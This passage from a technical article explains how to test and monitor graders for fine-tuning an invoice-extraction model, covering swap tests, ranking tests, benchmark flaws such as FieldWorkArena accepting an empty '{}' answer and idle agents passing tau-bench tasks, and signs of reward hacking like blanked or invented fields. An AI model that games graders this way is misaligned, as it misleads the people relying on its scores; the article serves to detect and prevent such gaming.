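other = mean(score(g, row) for g, row in zip(swapped, rows))
```

Both averages cover the same objects, paired with different rows, so any difference between them must come from the rows. A schema-only grader gives two identical averages, however strict the schema is.

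With a good grader, `other` is low but not necessarily 0, because some invoices share values. If 80% of the invoices are in dollars and the rest in euros, two random invoices have the same currency 68% of the time. Those matches alone give the repaired grader an average of 0.17. The customer can calculate this baseline by counting how many swapped values match.

Swapping one field at a time can find bugs that a full swap could hide. If the grader looks up the gold amount under the wrong key and skips the field when it finds nothing, swapping only the amount won't lower the score. In a full swap, the other three fields would still lower the score.

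Passing the swap test isn't enough. The containment and grounding graders both give the TechSupplies answer 0, yet both reward copied text.

### Running the tests through an API

OpenAI has two endpoints for testing a grader without starting a training job, but they are useful only to the remaining customers of its fine-tuning service.

The validate endpoint receives the grader's definition and nothing else, so it can't tell whether the scores make sense. The run endpoint also takes a dataset row and a sample output, and scores that output. The swapped answer for the Acme invoice would look like this:

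```python
payload = {
    "grader": grader,
    "item": {"vendor": "Acme Corp", "date": "2024-03-15",
             "amount": 1250.00, "currency": "USD"},
    "model_sample": json.dumps({
        "vendor": "TechSupplies Inc", "date": "2024-01-08",
        "amount": 340, "currency": "EUR"}),
}
```

Testing seven outputs for each of 50 invoices would take 350 calls to the endpoint. If the grader is written in Python, the customer can test it faster by running the function on their own computer. OpenAI lists the exact version of each library it installs, so the customer can install the same versions and then use the endpoint for a few final checks. Customers of other providers can test their own grading code the same way.

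OpenAI also advises customers who use a model as the grader to collect answers that experts have already ranked and confirm that the grader puts them in the same order. The check works just as well for code. Four outputs for the Acme invoice could be:

1. The correct object
2. The correct object with the wrong date
3. The correct object with the wrong date and vendor
4. Three empty strings and an amount of 0

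The repaired grader scores the four outputs 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0. The tutorial's grader scores all four 1, so the customer should count ties as failures.

For model graders, OpenAI recommends adding edge cases to this set as the customer discovers them and changes the prompt. The customer should rerun the whole set after each change, since a fix for one case can break another.

### Two benchmarks that gave credit for nothing

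Benchmarks also use graders, and two of them had flaws that an empty answer would have exposed.

Fujitsu and Carnegie Mellon University built FieldWorkArena to test AI agents on questions about factories, warehouses and shops, using videos, images and manuals. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, audited it and seven other benchmarks, as *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, April 2026) reported. *Every Major Agent Benchmark Just Got Hacked. Here’s What Still Holds Up* reports that an agent could pass all 890 FieldWorkArena tasks by sending `{}`, because the validator never compared answers with the ground truth. *Stop trusting LLM benchmarks* (hrbrmstr, 2026) also reports that the validator didn't check whether answers were correct.

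The flaw probably didn't affect the benchmark's published results. *FieldWorkArena* (Takahashi, Moteki and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate program that compares each agent's log with the ground truth. That program gave five models overall scores between 0.35 and 0.52, whereas a check that accepted everything would have given them all 1. It is unclear whether Fujitsu has since fixed the validator.

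The separate program would also benefit from a ranking test. Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that its model judge often accepts wrong answers. Their printed formula for questions about time also gives an exact answer a score of 0 and raises the score as the error grows. This is probably a misprint, and scoring one exact answer and one wrong one would show whether it is.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the Berkeley team, includes a checklist for benchmark developers. One item is to run an agent that returns an empty response to every task and treat any score above zero as a flaw. Others are to confirm that the code calls its validation functions and to test scorers with inputs that shouldn't match.

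The rule about empty responses needs an exception for tasks where doing nothing is right. In the benchmark tau-bench, for example, an agent talks to a simulated customer and can change records in a company's database. Some customers ask for things the company's policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and the grader checks that the database hasn't changed.

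Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that did nothing passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where an agent based on GPT-4o passed only 35%. The idle agent passed when the correct result was an unchanged database, even though it hadn't looked up the ticket or told the customer anything.

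The benchmark has changed since then, but this part of its design seems to remain:

- Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announces corrections to the airline, retail and telecom tasks after outside audits, mostly for wrong expected actions and ambiguities.
- *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) reports that the March 2026 release still scores airline tasks by the final database and any required outputs.
- Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, describes an airline task in which the agent still has to refuse a cancellation.

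An idle agent can therefore probably still pass some tasks, though the current share is unclear.

On invoices, an output of all nulls may also correctly score above zero, since 80% of invoices have no purchase-order number, for example. The customer should compare the score with the share of gold values that are blank. If the score is higher, the grader has a bug. If the two are equally high, the grader works, but the dataset gives a model a lot of credit for leaving fields empty.

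Grading problems of this kind may be common. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent flagged major problems in 25.7% of the tasks, but that figure includes unclear instructions and broken software environments as well as graders that accept trivially wrong outputs.

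### What to track for each field

A grader can pass all these tests and still have a weakness that the model learns to exploit during training, so the customer should run the model on the same held-out invoices at regular intervals and track other metrics besides the reward.

| Measure | Compare it with | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Blank rate of each field | The share of blank gold values | A widening gap in either direction |
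| Number of distinct values | The number among the gold values | A few vendor names for many suppliers, or one date that keeps recurring |
| Overlap with the invoice text | The overlap for the gold values | A fall, which suggests invention, or whole lines in one field, which suggest copying |
| Output length, without any reasoning | The length of the gold objects | A steady drift away from it |
| Value accuracy | The average reward | Reward rises while accuracy stays flat or falls |

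Placeholders such as "N/A" should count as blanks. Length is the weakest of these signals, because a model can shorten its output harmlessly by leaving out spaces and line breaks.

Checking the blank rate takes less labelling than checking value accuracy, because someone only has to mark whether each invoice has a date, not type the date in. A script can then count omissions and fabrications separately. This is better than comparing overall blank rates, where the two errors can cancel out.

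Im's study of 2,160 customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, suggests that such a simple comparison can catch a lot. One check compared only whether a task called for a database change with whether the agent made one. It caught all 11 forbidden changes that human annotators had confirmed, while a model judge reading the transcripts passed at least 10 of them. The simple check had an advantage because it used the benchmark's gold data to determine whether a change was expected.

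In the same study, a model judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's scoring only 56.2% of the time. A customer who runs a model grader twice and gets the same scores therefore still doesn't know whether those scores are accurate.

#### A run that looks successful

The figures in this example are invented. A customer trains a model with the tutorial's grader and tests it on held-out invoices, all of which name a vendor.

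| | Start | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Outputs that parse | 72% | 86% | 96% |
| Blank vendors, among outputs that parse | 5% | 18% | 40% |
| Correct vendors, among outputs that parse | 90% | 77% | 57% |
| Correct vendors, among all outputs | 65% | 66% | 55% |

The reward rises throughout training, and at the midpoint the overall share of correct vendors is also up by one percentage point. By then the model leaves the vendor field blank far more often, but more of its outputs parse, and the two effects roughly cancel. At that stage, only the rows limited to outputs that parse show the problem.

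The table also shows that when the model fills in the vendor, it is right about 95% of the time, both at the start (90/95) and at the end (57/60). It reads names as well as before but writes fewer of them. The next step would be to check which names have disappeared. If most are long or contain quotation marks, the model is probably avoiding values that tend to break the JSON.

A customer who sees this should stop the job and change the grader, since nothing in the current reward would lead further training to bring the vendors back. OpenAI says it intends to make grader hacking easier to spot during training, but because the service is closing, customers will probably have to compute these measures themselves.

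### How many records to check by hand

Suppose a fault affects 5% of outputs. The chance that a random sample of *n* outputs contains no faulty one is 0.95ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, that has to be 0.05 or less:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) ≈ 58.4

The customer therefore needs 59 records. Rarer faults need many more:

| Share of outputs with the fault | Records needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
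| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For small shares, dividing 3 by the share gives nearly the same answer. The tutorial's 50 test prompts would be enough to detect a fault that affects about 5.8% of outputs or more, if someone checked the values.

At the annotation speeds in the ExtractBench study, labelling four fields on 59 invoices would take about 1.5 to 2.5 hours. A training run that makes the model worse would waste much more time.

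The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every fault. A reviewer who skims the outputs without opening the invoices will miss most invented vendors. If the reviewer notices only half the faults, the effective rate is 2.5% and the sample must grow to 119.

Finding one fault also doesn't show how common it is. To estimate a rate of about 5% to within 2 percentage points, the customer would need around 460 records.

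Fields that are often empty need their own sample. If 20% of invoices have a purchase-order number and the model gets 5% of those wrong, only 1% of all invoices have the error. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one such error, the customer would need to check 299 invoices chosen at random from the full set, or 59 chosen at random from those that have the number.

### What the tests miss

The hardest fault to find is filler that is wrong only on rare inputs. Suppose two of the customer's 200 training invoices are bad scans with no gold date, and the grader gives full marks for any date when the gold date is missing. A model could learn to read every clear invoice correctly but make up dates for the two bad scans.

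Credit for wrong dates is hard to see in the average score of the trivial outputs. If the grader gives this credit on two of 200 four-field invoices, the average score of a wrong answer rises by only 0.0025. Listing the score for each row works better, because the customer can then investigate any row where a wrong date earned credit.

Monitoring has the same difficulty. If bad scans make up 1% of invoices, invented dates on those scans can lower overall date accuracy by at most one percentage point. A random check of 59 outputs has a 45% chance of including at least one bad scan, and even then the reviewer may not be able to tell from the scan that the date is invented.

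The remedy is to test rare cases separately, but they are hard to collect. If 1% of invoices are bad scans, finding 59 of them takes about 5,900 invoices. A customer can instead make bad scans by blurring clear invoices whose values are already known. Altering known invoices also works for unusual currencies, missing dates and credit notes, but not for a type of invoice that nobody thought to include.

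Errors in the gold values are also hard to detect. If the annotators typed the due date instead of the invoice date, measured accuracy on held-out records still rises with the reward, and only a second person reading the invoices would notice the mistake.

A fixed list of tests also can't cover every shortcut. Shopify's model put a correct word in the wrong field, which none of the six trivial outputs would reveal. The customer may notice such patterns by reading some of the highest-scoring outputs from each stage of training, and can add each new one to the list of tests for the next grader.
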